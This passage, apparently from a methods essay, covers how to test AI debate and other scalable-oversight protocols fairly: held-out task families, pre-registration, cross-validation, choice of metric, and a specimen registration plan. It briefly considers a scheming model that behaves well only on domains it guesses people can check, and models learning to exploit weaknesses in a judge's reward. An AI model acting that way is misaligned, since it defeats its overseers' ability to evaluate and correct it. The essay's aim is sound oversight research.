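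Dellsén argues that fitting a hypothesis to existing data has one advantage, since nobody could have faked the data to suit a hypothesis that didn't exist yet. A team that has publicly predicted success has a motive to grade generously. Predictions still have value, but this motive is a reason to fix the ground truth beforehand or have someone else grade the results.

### When is full disclosure enough?

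If timing matters only as a sign of overfitting, readers who can see the whole search may not need to know the timing. Suppose the team with 20 variants publishes all 20 scores. Readers can check whether the scores are spread more widely than a standard error of 3 points would produce. If they aren't, the variants probably don't differ much, and the winner's 5.6 points are about what luck would give. When the team wrote down a short list of variants before it started, publishing every score helps readers judge overfitting as well as a prediction would.

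A complete log of the analyses is less useful when the team revises the protocol as it goes along. In 2016, the American Statistical Association said that researchers can't draw valid conclusions from p-values without knowing how many analyses were done, and which. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, agreed but added that one also needs to know what the researchers would have done with different data. A debate project's log might contain three versions of the prompt, but not the versions the team would have written after reading different transcripts. In Gelman and Loken's notation, the log records the final choices φ but not the function φ(y) that produced them from the data y. An exception is a search that software carries out by fixed rules, because anyone can run the same software on simulated data in which no protocol helps and see how large a benefit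 it reports.

*An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem* (Rubin, 2017) considers pre-registration and three alternatives: stricter significance thresholds, sensitivity analyses, and giving up the standard framework for hypothesis tests. A sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation under other reasonable choices, as Elasky and colleagues did when they reported debate's gain with a second prompt. This is informative and takes little extra work, but it covers only the choices somebody thought to vary.

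Gelman and Loken say pre-registration would hardly be possible for most of their own projects, partly because they study elections and economies, which they can't rerun, and partly because they learned so much by looking at the data. The first problem barely applies to oversight research, since models can hold a thousand new debates in an afternoon. For the second, Gelman and Loken suggest exploring freely and then running a separate pre-registered replication. They describe a team of psychologists that did this after finding a large and significant link between political attitudes and perception. The team estimated that the replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting the effect, but the result was not significant (p = 0.59).

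Disclosure does nothing about local effects, however complete it is. Twenty honest scores on reading comprehension contain no information about mathematics.

### What does each remedy protect against?

Holding out task families guards against tuning the protocol to the tasks it is tested on, and pre-registration against changing the question or the analysis after seeing the results. A team can easily do one without the other.

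Suppose a team freezes its protocol and tests it on mathematics, a domain it didn't use in development, but pre-registers nothing. Judges get 70% right with debate, 70% alone, 71% with open consultancy and 64% with assigned consultancy. The team reports that debate beat consultancy by 6 points on a new domain. The claim is true, and the protocol could not have overfit to mathematics, but the team chose the baseline after seeing the four results.

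Leaving the measure of success open gives researchers just as much freedom to pick a favorable result. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to predict how often people would share a post on social media. Accuracy was close to 100% when the task was to predict whether a post would get at least 10 shares, because few posts do and answering "no" every time is nearly always right. With the same data and the same kind of model, predictions of the number of shares explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who had tried both could publish the first result as a success and leave out the second.

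Suppose another team spends six months improving debate on QuALITY. It then registers a prediction that debate will beat open consultancy by at least 5 points on 500 new QuALITY questions, with the measure and the exclusion rules fixed. Debate wins by 7 points. The team followed its plan, so selection can't explain the result, but debate may still work only when there is a story to quote from. Hofman and colleagues make the general point that a researcher can pre-register a test on unrepresentative data, and that registration doesn't stop a result from failing under different conditions.

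Registration also depends on people sticking to the plan. Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students use a registration form on a prediction problem. One had registered a plan to fill in missing values with the mean, came to prefer the most common value, and kept to the mean because of the form. But when asked, three of the six said that after a disappointing test result they would go back to the test data to improve their models. An oversight team that did this with a held-out family would turn it into a development family, and would need a new held-out family for its next test.

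## Which tasks should be held out, and who should choose them?

A team that holds out tasks has to decide how much they should differ from the tasks it used for development. Suppose a team developed a debate protocol on QuALITY, with two given answers to each question, a hidden story to quote from, and an answer key written by people. The table lists six kinds of task the team could hold out, roughly in order of how much they differ from that setup.

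| What is new | Example | Overfitting it can reveal | Overfitting it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | QuALITY questions about unused stories | Lucky variants, rules fitted to particular questions | Anything that works on QuALITY in general |
| Difficulty | QuALITY questions that few models get right | Rules that help only when one quotation settles the matter | Reliance on the habits of QuALITY's question writers |
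| Dataset | Another group's multiple-choice questions on long texts | Reliance on how QuALITY's writers phrase wrong answers | Reliance on choosing between given answers |
| Format | The same stories, but debaters write their own answers | Reliance on knowing that one of two answers is right | Reliance on having a text to quote |
| Subject | Multiple-choice mathematics | Reliance on quotations | Reliance on answer keys that people wrote |
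| Source of ground truth | Programs that pass or fail hidden tests | A tendency to agree with the people who wrote the key, mistakes included | Problems that arise only when there is no key |

The first three are within one task family. The order is only a rule of thumb, because very hard QuALITY questions may differ more from the development questions than an easy second dataset does.

Most of the evidence about these splits comes from training models, not from testing oversight protocols. A protocol made of a few prompts has fewer ways to overfit than a trained network, so it may transfer better.

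For harder questions, the team has to say who finds them hard. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, rated the questions in six datasets using the results of thousands of language models. They used a formula from educational testing:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. A model answers correctly 73% of the time when its ability is one unit above the question's difficulty, and 27% of the time when it is one unit below. Kordi and colleagues sorted each dataset into ten difficulty levels, trained models on one level and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels, and sometimes made models worse on distant ones. Human measures of difficulty did not reliably predict difficulty for models. For example, the number of reasoning steps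 had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models on one mathematics dataset and −0.08 on another. In a debate experiment, the useful questions are those that are harder for the judge but that the debaters can still answer.

A dataset with a new name may contain old material. *OPT-IML* (Iyer, Lin and colleagues, 2022) merged eight collections into about 2,000 language tasks and tested models on new examples, new datasets and new categories of task. One popular reading-comprehension dataset appeared in almost all the collections, so the researchers searched for shared 13-word sequences and inspected by hand about 14,000 pairs of training and test tasks that overlapped noticeably. The debate team should do the same check. It should also hold out whole stories rather than single questions, because QuALITY has several questions about each story.

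Changing a problem's format can affect whether training generalizes, even when the problem stays the same. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) gave small models planning problems in plain language, as graphs and as code. A typical problem asks for the shortest time to finish a recipe when some steps can overlap. Training on graphs or code did not reliably help with the plain-language versions. One model trained on graphs added up the times of all the steps instead of finding the longest chain of steps that had to follow one another.

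There is less evidence about new sources of ground truth. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses mathematics problems to study reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). It includes a warning that a model judge may be much worse at telling sound arguments from persuasive or flattering ones when there is no objective answer.

Moving from QuALITY to programming simultaneously changes the subject, the format, the ground truth and what the judge can see, so although success would be impressive, failure would be hard to explain. It makes sense to change one thing at a time during development, for example by letting the judge see the story, and to save the distant families for the final test.

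### Distant tasks can be easy to pass

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) found in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* that a large change between training and test data is not always revealing. They studied reward models, which predict which of two responses follows an instruction better. They built 69 distribution shifts, each pairing a source dataset for training with a target dataset for testing. Six of the eight categories of shift are "extreme", meaning the target is very different from the source: another skill, harder questions, better responses, another language or encoding, another context, or puzzles unlike ordinary internet text. The other two "probe" for particular failures, such as copying human misconceptions, or preferring short answers because the better ones were shorter in training.

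The extreme shifts were often easy. A reward model based on LLaMA-30B, trained only on Python programming, chose the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time (guessing would give 50%). It did much worse on the probes. For example, after training on ordinary instructions, it preferred blatantly disobedient responses when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying. Accuracy across the shifts correlated strongly (r = 0.7) with the accuracy of an untrained rule that picks whichever response is more predictable to the language model. Clymer and colleagues concluded that the model had learned features that usually accompany instruction-following, rather than how to judge whether a response followed the instruction.

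The same could happen with debate. Mathematics is very different from reading comprehension, but in both, the true answer may usually be easier to argue fluently. Trick questions about stories are much closer to QuALITY but could still expose a judge who rewards fluency.

Clymer and colleagues also collected 15 difficult shifts into a benchmark and compared ways of training on it. Their main measure is differential elicitation:

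DE = (S − Z) / T

S is accuracy on the target after training on the source, Z is the accuracy of the untrained rule, and T is roughly the best accuracy the model reaches when it can also train on the target. The best method, which reads the model's internal representations, scored 12% out of a possible 48% or so, and standard fine-tuning scored 4%. The best method was still near or below chance on 6 of the 15 shifts. However, Clymer and colleagues picked these shifts partly because standard fine-tuning did badly on them, which biases the comparison against fine-tuning. Averaged over the extreme shifts, both methods scored 7%. Over the probes, the best method scored 14% and standard fine-tuning scored 9%.

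More recent work on AI judges also shows uneven transfer. *JudgePanel* (2026) reports that models trained for judging, including some with 70 billion parameters, did not do consistently well across four benchmarks. *RM-OPD* (2026) tested a new training method for reward models on creative writing, which was outside the training domains. The new method beat the usual one by 5.3 points at picking the best of several responses but trailed it by 2.8 points at comparing two, so either held-out test alone would have been misleading.

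### Greenblatt's proposal

In December 2023, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed testing oversight techniques on domains that closely resemble the ones of real concern, including in difficulty, but where researchers have ground truth. For example, string theory could stand in for theoretical work on AI alignment. Researchers would keep string theorists out of the experiment, apply the technique, and then ask them whether the AI had reproduced important results. Because the test would use the same powerful models that developers were worried about, the technique would only have to generalize from one domain to a similar one, not from weak models to strong ones.

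In *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, published the same month, Ansh Radhakrishnan gave a reason to expect such domains to exist. Designing secure cryptographic protocols may be as hard as making AI safe, and people may be better at checking the protocols only because they have worked on them for longer. This doesn't settle whether checkable domains resemble the others, which is a harder question.

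Greenblatt wanted researchers to also use the checkable domains for tuning, and suggested cross-validating across several of them because methods tuned this way could overfit. The risk is greatest for methods with many adjustable parameters, such as training a whole model. Greenblatt expected these tests to work fairly well unless the model was deliberately sabotaging them. A scheming model could probably guess which domains people can check and behave well only on those.

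### Leave-one-family-out cross-validation

Cross-validation gives every family a turn as the held-out one. With five families (stories, mathematics, programming, law exams and visual puzzles), it works like this:

1. Write down the families, the variants of the protocol to consider, and the rule for choosing among them.
2. Set one family aside, say programming.
3. Tune the protocol on the other four and choose the best variant.
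4. Freeze that variant, run it on programming, and record how far it beats the baseline.
5. Go back to the original protocol, set aside mathematics instead, and repeat until every family has had a turn.
6. Report all five results and their average. For actual use, tune once more on all five.

The five rounds may produce five different protocols, so the average describes the tuning procedure rather than any one protocol. It estimates how well a protocol tuned this way would do on a sixth family of the same general kind.

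That estimate is rough when there are few families. If debate's leads are 8, 7, 6, 1 and −2 points, the average is 4, but a standard 95% interval runs from about −1 to 9. Thousands more questions per family would hardly narrow the interval, because most of the variation is between families.

Every tuning decision has to happen inside the loop. The team might instead try 20 prompts on all five families, keep the one with the best average, and use the loop only to choose the number of turns. If none of the prompts helps and each family's score has a standard error of 3 points, the average over five families has a standard error of 3 / √5 = 1.34 points, and the best of 20 prompts will look about 1.87 × 1.34 = 2.5 points better than the baseline. Running the loop on the same questions will reproduce those 2.5 points, because the supposedly held-out family's scores were used to pick the prompt.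 Fresh questions would remove the luck, but the prompt would still be one that happened to suit these five families. Choices that don't feel like tuning, such as capping the length of quotations or dropping a family whose answer key looks unreliable, also have to be made inside the loop.

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google (2021) sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters and, for each cluster they tested, trained a separate model without that cluster. They also left out closely related tasks. For example, when they tested whether a model could tell if one sentence follows from another, they removed paraphrasing from training too. Their model, FLAN, beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. But for that count, they chose each dataset's instruction template by its score on development examples, so the choice used answers from the held-out task. They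 also reported the average over all templates, which avoids this problem.

Wei and colleagues could start each round from the same untrained copy of the model, but the researchers can't start afresh. Someone who has read 200 programming debates in the first round will remember them in the second, when programming is held out. Unless a different team runs each round, or software does the tuning by fixed rules, only the first round is a clean test.

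### A lesson from image recognition

Researchers in image recognition had already spent about a decade on a similar problem, called domain generalization. They train a classifier on several kinds of image, such as photographs, cartoons and paintings, and test it on a kind it hasn't seen, such as sketches. By 2020 they had published dozens of specialised algorithms. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) pointed out that many of the papers did not explain how they had chosen their settings, so the choices might have depended on the test images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reran eight specialised algorithms and plain training on seven datasets with equal tuning effort, training 45,900 networks in total.

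| How they chose the settings | Plain training | Best specialised algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Spare images from the training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% |
| Leaving out one training domain at a time | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| Images from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.4% |

No specialised algorithm beat plain training by more than a point on average. Choosing settings by their results on the test domain, even with only 20 checks allowed, improved plain training by about two points, more than any algorithm did. Plain training also outscored the best published results, probably because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a bigger network and tuned it carefully. They note that the other algorithms might improve with the same treatment. The equivalent mistake in debate research is to spend months on the debate prompts and an afternoon on the consultancy baseline. A fair comparison tunes the baseline with the same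 procedure and budget.

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" argues that a domain generalization algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. The same applies to oversight protocols, because people who use one on a new task will have to set the number of turns and the length of the speeches without an answer key.

Leaving out one training domain at a time was a worse way to choose settings than using spare images from all of them. For plain training, about four-fifths of the gap comes from one artificial dataset, in which the link between colour and label changes from domain to domain. The result applies only to choosing settings, since the final score in every row of the table comes from a domain that the networks had not trained on. An oversight team could likewise choose its variant using questions pooled from the four development families, as long as it doesn't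 use the fifth to choose.

The other obstacle is the number of experiments required. *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts are Domain Generalizable Learners* (2022) reports that few recent methods used leave-one-domain-out selection because it takes so many. Running that many debates between models is feasible, but it may not be with human judges.

### Who should choose the families?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that leaving out one domain at a time relies on the assumption that all domains, including future ones, come from a common distribution. Nobody has such a distribution for oversight tasks, so what a test shows depends on how someone picked the task families.

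Authors usually choose the held-out tasks for their own protocols. Elasky and colleagues surveyed the available benchmarks and chose the hardest single-turn ones they could find with reliable automatic grading. This is sensible, but it favours tasks where a judge can check a critic's claim by working through an example. Results on task families chosen by authors apply to those families and don't give an average rate or a worst case for others. A failure on these tasks is more convincing than a success, because authors have little reason to choose tasks that make their protocol look bad.

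A team can estimate a protocol's average failure rate from a random draw from a published list, provided it freezes the protocol before the draw. If debate succeeds on all ten families drawn from a long list, the failure rate on the whole list could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. With five out of five, it could be as high as 45%. The estimate applies only to the list, and an average over six kinds of science exam and one kind of programming mostly reflects performance on science exams. Random draws are also bad at finding rare failures. If a protocol fails on 2 families out of 40, a draw of 8 will miss both 64% of the time.

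A neutral outside party can hold tasks that the developers have never seen. *CoNLL 2017 Shared Task* (Zeman, Popel and colleagues, 2017) describes a competition for programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences. The organisers kept the test data hidden until the evaluation was over, and included four languages missing from the training data to encourage methods that work across languages. Zeman (2017), in *Surprise languages*, told participants on 1 May that these were Buryat, Kurmanji, North Sámi and Upper Sorbian. Participants got about 20 annotated sentences in each and had one week before the evaluation began. The organisers of the CASP experiment have used the same approach since 1994, asking teams to predict protein structures that are not yet public.

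Having an outsider choose the held-out tasks protects against authors tuning the protocol to those tasks or picking ones that favour it. But unless the outsider draws the tasks at random from a wider set, the result covers only the tasks they thought worth testing and doesn't estimate how often the protocol works across that set.

A critic who wants the protocol to fail provides evidence about the worst case. One confirmed failure disproves the claim that the protocol works everywhere. If a capable critic searches hard and finds nothing, that is some evidence of robustness, and its strength depends on the critic's skill, time and access to the protocol. Neither result shows how common failures are. The worst case matters most when developers use the judge's verdicts as a training signal, because a model in training may learn to exploit any weaknesses in the reward, as Clymer and colleagues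 point out.

Critics can also be fooled by chance. Suppose debate really helps by 4 points on every task family, and a critic tests 20 families, measuring each effect with a standard error of 3 points. The lowest of the 20 results will on average fall 5.6 points below the true effect, at 4 − 5.6 = −1.6 points, which looks like a failure. The critic should repeat the test on new questions from that family before announcing a failure.

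### What if the outsiders choose badly?

Developers may reasonably object that an outsider could pick unfair or irrelevant tasks, on which failure would reveal little about debate. The answer key might be wrong, the debaters might know no more than the judge, or the task might be too long for the models to read.

The two sides can deal with much of this by agreeing on entry conditions before anyone chooses a task family. For debate, they might require that the debater beats the judge by at least 10 points when each answers alone, that the judge alone gets less than 85% right, and that experts confirm at least 95% of a sample of the answer key. Someone other than the developers can check these conditions without running any debates. The CoNLL organisers had similar conditions. They left out collections with fewer than 10,000 words of test data, withdrew an Italian test set that overlapped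 with training data, and dropped Korean because they couldn't make its word divisions consistent in time.

Entry conditions can also remove the tasks that matter most. Clymer and colleagues had an undergraduate check samples from seven of their datasets. The student agreed with the answer key 94% of the time on average, but only 61% on one dataset, where the task was to predict which of two comments in an online debate forum had received more votes. A rule requiring 90% agreement would have excluded that dataset, even though its key came from recorded votes and the student may just have found the task hard. Oversight is for tasks that people find hard, so the condition should test whether the key is right, not whether an ordinary person agrees with it.

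Conditions on which tasks qualify also narrow the claim. If the developers require the critic to classify solutions better than the judge does, a success shows only that debate works on tasks where it does. The result is still useful if the developers state this restriction and the outsider reports how many task families the conditions excluded. Passing on 9 of 10 families is much less impressive if the outsider had to reject 50 others to find those 10.

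## What should be promised in advance, and what counts as failure?

A registration works if a stranger could tell from it and the finished data whether the prediction came true, without asking the team anything. Simonsohn (2024), in *A Hidden Confound in a Psych Methods Pre‑registrations Critique*, argues that a registration should contain only what helps readers tell planned analyses from later ones, because few people read long registrations. Simonsohn, who helped design the registry AsPredicted, examined a registration that other researchers had scored 8 out of 100 for informativeness. A 49-word summary of it was enough to specify the hypothesis, outcome measure, conditions, analysis and sample size. A test of debate involves more choices, but the promises can still fit on a page, with the prompts and code attached.

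### What goes into a registration

The team attaches every prompt word for word, along with the number of turns, the length limits and the sampling settings. It also lists what may still change, because a debate prompt written for stories won't work unchanged on computer programs. Elasky and colleagues kept the same roles for both of their task families and changed only the definition of a correct answer. A team could leave that definition blank and let whoever supplies the task family fill it in. The team also needs a rule for bug fixes. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a set of registered studies of a language model, required a new, separately labelled set of results after any repair that changed the text sent to the model, the parsing, the scoring or the order of calls.

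A name like "GPT-4" doesn't identify a model precisely enough, because providers sometimes update a model without changing its name. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, asks researchers to record the exact version, the date of access and, for downloadable models, a fingerprint of the weights. These details should be recorded for the judge as well as the debaters.

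The registration also fixes the baseline and its prompts. In Elasky and colleagues' study, a simpler judge prompt halved debate's lead, mainly by improving the baseline, open consultancy, which gained 8.2 points of macro-F1 while debate gained 1.4. The simpler prompt left out four blocks of instructions, mostly telling the judge to be sceptical and check things for itself. Open consultancy is also hard to beat. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight protocol had outperformed it with human judges and a modern frontier model as the consultant.

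The team then states the smallest gain worth having. Debate costs more than consultancy, so a lead of half a point may be real but useless. This figure also determines the sample size. In a conventional test, a gain must be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being detected. Elasky and colleagues' two unsuccessful pairings, with nearly 1,000 programming problems each, had standard errors of 1.2 and 1.7 points, so they could detect gains of about 3 to 5 points. The interval for one of the puzzle pairings implies a standard error of about 4.2 points, so a test with 120 puzzles could reliably detect only gains of 12 points or more. Detecting a 5-point gain would take nearly 700 such puzzles.

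Exclusions are easy to get wrong because they usually seem routine. Elasky and colleagues reran one pairing with a different small judge, which often got stuck repeating itself, and decided the results were too noisy to report. They were probably right, but readers can't know whether they would have left out equally noisy results that favoured debate. A written cut-off, set in advance, would settle this. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, registered a rule to retry an unreadable answer once before dropping it, and to discard any model with more than half of its answers unreadable. A question excluded from one condition should also be excluded from the other. If hard questions crash debates more often than consultancies, dropping them only from the debates makes debate look better.

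A stopping rule prevents the team from checking the results every hundred questions and stopping when debate happens to be ahead. PCI Registered Reports, a platform that reviews study plans before researchers carry them out, allows early looks at the results if the plan lists them and corrects for them. A run can also end early for reasons unrelated to its results. *Visible but Not Avoided* (2026), a study of whether language models propose options again after a rejection, lost one run after 179 of about 2,484 planned calls because a shared account reached its spending limit. Those calls covered too few cases for any registered test, so the researchers published the raw replies without analysing them.

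Plans also go wrong in ways that no rule covers. PCI Registered Reports tells authors to ask for advice before they finish collecting data, and later to report what changed, why and when. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in language models' mathematics, froze six plans and disclosed that it later withdrew one numeric pass mark. Disclosing this matters even though no data changed, because withdrawing a pass mark removes one way for a prediction to fail.

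### Fixing the date

A team can backdate a plan kept on its own computer, or delete it after disappointing results without anyone outside noticing. A public registry prevents both. According to the Open Science Framework's *Important Update to Registrations on OSF* (2015), OSF freezes and time-stamps each registration, and nobody can delete it. Researchers can hide the contents for a time, but the title, creation date and contributors remain visible. A team could still register five different predictions and mention only the one that came true, so AsPredicted flags registrations that are too similar and links similar ones filed within days of each other. If authors withdraw a study after PCI Registered Reports has accepted its plan, PCI publishes the plan with a reason for the withdrawal.

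If a document has to stay secret, such as a list of held-out tasks, a team can publish its hash to show that the document existed by that date. The SHA-256 algorithm turns any file into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and no one knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. The team publishes the string before the test and the file afterwards, and anyone can check that they match. *What Does a Harness Repair?* recorded a hash for every script, and its analysis stops if a file no longer matches its hash.

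The hash contains no date, so the team has to post it somewhere that it can't backdate. A date in git, the software that programmers use to record versions of their files, is weak evidence because users can set it themselves. An upload to a host that logs arrival times is better evidence. Readers also can't tell from a hash how many other predictions the team hashed, so a registry is better whenever the plan can be public.

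A reliable date on a pre-registered plan doesn't show how much the team already knew when they wrote it. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* froze its plans one model at a time and used lessons from the earlier models to set pass marks for the later ones, so its last prediction was less likely to fail than its first.

### The metric can decide the verdict

Most debate experiments measure judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge favours the right answer. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that this is the wrong measure. They give the example of a judge who believes whatever a usually truthful model says, and so scores well without providing any oversight.

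Their alternative is the agent score difference (ASD), which measures how much better a model does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. Experimenters run the protocol twice on each question, telling the model to argue for the true answer in one run and for the false answer in the other:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the model has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the model has argued for that answer. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they don't have to add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6 = 0.29, using natural logarithms. An ASD of zero means the model scores the same whether it tells the truth or lies, and a negative ASD means it scores higher by lying.

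Accuracy and ASD can rank two protocols in opposite orders. Suppose a model left to itself chooses the right answer 90% of the time. Under the first protocol, a trusting judge gives a probability of 0.9 to any answer the model argues for. Under the second, a sceptical judge gives 0.9 to 80% of the right answers the model argues for and 30% of the wrong ones, and 0.1 to the rest.

| | Trusting judge | Sceptical judge |
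|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the model is right 90% of the time | 90% | 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 70% = 79% |
| Average ASD | 0 | (0.8 − 0.3) × (log 0.9 − log 0.1) = 1.10 |
| Accuracy when the model is right 50% of the time | 50% | 75% |

A team that had registered accuracy as its measure would have to declare the trusting protocol the winner by 11 points, while a team that had registered ASD would choose the sceptical one. The sceptical judge is more accurate than the trusting one when the model is right less than 78% of the time. Accuracy is the better measure if people only want good answers from today's model, but ASD is better if they plan to train a model on the verdicts, because the trusting judge would reward right and wrong answers equally.

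ASD has its own weakness, as Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge, because it assumes that a model told to argue for a falsehood behaves like one that has deceptive goals. ASD scores also need to be compared with a good baseline. Sudhir and colleagues tested several protocols on 100 school mathematics problems with a small judge, GPT-4o-mini, using a variant of ASD that simplifies to 2 × (p(true) − p(false)), so that 2 is the maximum. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37, and the judge answering alone 1.24. Debate therefore scored about four times as high as consultancy, but the average probability the judge gave to the right answer was about 85% after debates with simultaneous speeches, compared with 81% without any help.

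### Failure, unsuitable tasks and studies that are too small

Suppose a team predicts a gain of at least 5 points on a new task family and measures a gain of 1.4, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 3.7. Elasky and colleagues measured this gain for the pairing of gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B. The interval excludes 5, so the study was large enough to show that the predicted gain wasn't there. With 120 puzzles, the interval would have run from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 9, and the study would have been too small to tell whether the prediction had failed.

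Whether the gpt-oss result counts as a failure depends on what was predicted in advance. It would refute a claim that debate always helps. But the critic was slightly worse than the judge at classifying solutions, so the pairing didn't meet Elasky and colleagues' condition. If a team had registered a prediction of a gain only for pairings where the critic is better, it would consider this pairing unsuitable, and the result would not count for or against the protocol.

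This is a reasonable distinction, but it gives the team an excuse for every bad result unless someone decides which families are suitable without seeing how the protocol did. Suppose debate has a 50% chance of succeeding on each of 20 families. The team will typically get about 10 successes and 10 failures. If it then looks into the failures and finds plausible reasons why 8 of those families were unsuitable, it can report 10 successes out of 12. Each reason may be true, but the figure is still misleading because nobody looked for similar problems in the 10 successes.

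PCI Registered Reports asks authors to specify "outcome-neutral" checks, which test whether the data can answer the research question and don't depend on the hypothesis. Its example is a 1993 study that used the Galileo spacecraft to look for signs of life on Earth, where the answer was known. A debate study can check for a capability gap between the critic and the judge before any debate takes place. The critic states whether it agrees with each solution, the judge classifies the same solutions unaided, and both sets of answers are compared with the answer key.

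The other half of Elasky and colleagues' condition, that the judge must check the critic's claims, can't be an entry check in the same way. They measured it by reading debate transcripts, and counted only those in which the judge had reached the correct verdict. Using that measure to choose families would select them partly by debate's results.

### A specimen registration

The registration below is invented. It turns the first half of Elasky and colleagues' condition, which they proposed after seeing their data, into a prediction that could fail.

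| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Debate beats open consultancy by at least 5 points of macro-F1 in at least 10 of 12 qualifying families |
| Families | Outsiders publish a numbered list after the team freezes the protocol; the first 12 that qualify count |
| Entry check | On 400 tasks kept apart from the test, the critic's macro-F1 is at least 10 points above that of the judge seeing only the solution; nobody runs a debate on the family before this check |
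| Protocol | One proposer, one critic, two rounds, attached prompts; the outsiders fill in the definition of a correct answer |
| Models | Named versions of the debater and the judge, with no substitutions |
| Baseline | Open consultancy with the same proposer, solutions and judge, tuned with the same budget as debate |
| Sample and stopping | 1,000 tasks per family; no analysis until all the runs have ended |
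| Exclusions | None; after one retry, an unreadable verdict counts as wrong |
| Verdict on a family | Too small to tell if the 95% interval extends more than 4 points either side; otherwise success if the lead is at least 5 points, and failure if it is less |
| Overall verdict | Success with 10 or more successes; failure with 3 or more failures; too small to tell with neither; unsuitable if fewer than 12 families qualify |
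| Deviations | The team reports each change with its date and reason; results from a changed prompt or model don't count towards the verdict |
| Pilot runs | 20 prompts on four development families, with all scores attached |

The entry check requires a 10-point gap because debate can't add much if the critic is only slightly better than the judge. In Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings, judges who saw the critic's view scored within 3 points of the critic.

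The threshold is 10 because a protocol whose true lead is exactly 5 points in every family would then be unlikely to pass. In each family, its measured lead is equally likely to fall above or below 5 points. If the families are independent, the chance of at least 10 successes in 12 is therefore (66 + 12 + 1) / 2¹² = 79 / 4,096, or about 1.9%. Requiring only 9 would raise this to 7.3%. A useless protocol would reach a measured lead of 5 points in fewer than 1% of families at this level of precision.

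The test is therefore strict, since debate would need a true lead of about 7 points in every family to have an 80% chance of passing. The calculation also depends on the families being independent. If the 12 were four groups of three near-identical families that succeeded or failed together, coin flips would pass the test 1 time in 16, or 6.3%.

Here is how the team would have to score three invented sets of results:

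| Results | Rejected at entry | Successes | Failures | Too small | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 10 | 2 | 0 | Success |
| B | 5 | 8 | 4 | 0 | Failure |
| C | 2 | 8 | 1 | 3 | Too small to tell |

In A, the team can say its prediction held, as long as it also reports that 3 of the 15 families it checked lacked a large enough capability gap.

In B, the prediction fails even if debate was ahead in all 12 families, with an average lead of 8 points. Coin flips would produce 8 or more successes out of 12 about 19% of the time. The team may still publish the average lead as an unplanned finding, and it may be the most useful number in the paper. If the team suspects that judges in the four failed families didn't check the critic's claims, it needs new families to test that idea.

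In C, the provider withdrew the judge model before the team finished three families. Depending on the results for those three, the total could have reached 11 successes or 4 failures. Finishing them with a newer judge would be a different test, because a stronger judge tends to shrink debate's lead.

### Is it worth registering experiments that cost almost nothing?

Registration is still unusual in AI research. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, noted that AI conferences and journals didn't require it, although the NeurIPS conference held workshops on it in 2020 and 2021. Vaccaro's position paper, published at the ICML conference in 2026, argues for registering experiments in which AI models replace human participants. Most of its argument also applies to experiments in which models act as debaters and judges.

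To show how much results depend on the researcher's choices, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency for an arbitrary number to pull later estimates towards it. Combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances for the anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. Some versions showed strong anchoring, some showed none and some showed the reverse. Vaccaro calls this an illustration rather than a study of anchoring. It probably overstates the effect of these choices, since most researchers would average over the five questions instead of choosing one.

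Vaccaro's template has fields for most of the items in the specimen. It also includes instructions to separate planned analyses from exploratory ones, to list in advance every prompt or model that will be used to check robustness, and to report them all. Plans may have stages, as long as researchers set the rules for moving between them in advance. For instance, a researcher could commit to using harder items if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%.

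The most demanding field, on pilot runs, requires researchers to disclose how many prompts they tried, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Vaccaro doesn't regard trying 15 prompts as misconduct, but readers need to know about it. *Visible but Not Avoided*, for example, discloses ten pilot calls, used only to check that the software could read the replies.

Vaccaro answers six objections to registration, two of which are fairly easy to meet. Registration doesn't require significance tests, because a team can register an estimate or a forecast instead. It also allows unexpected discoveries, as long as the team labels them as unexpected. A third objection is that any single registered design is an arbitrary choice among thousands. Vaccaro accepts this and suggests registering a set of designs with a rule for combining the results.

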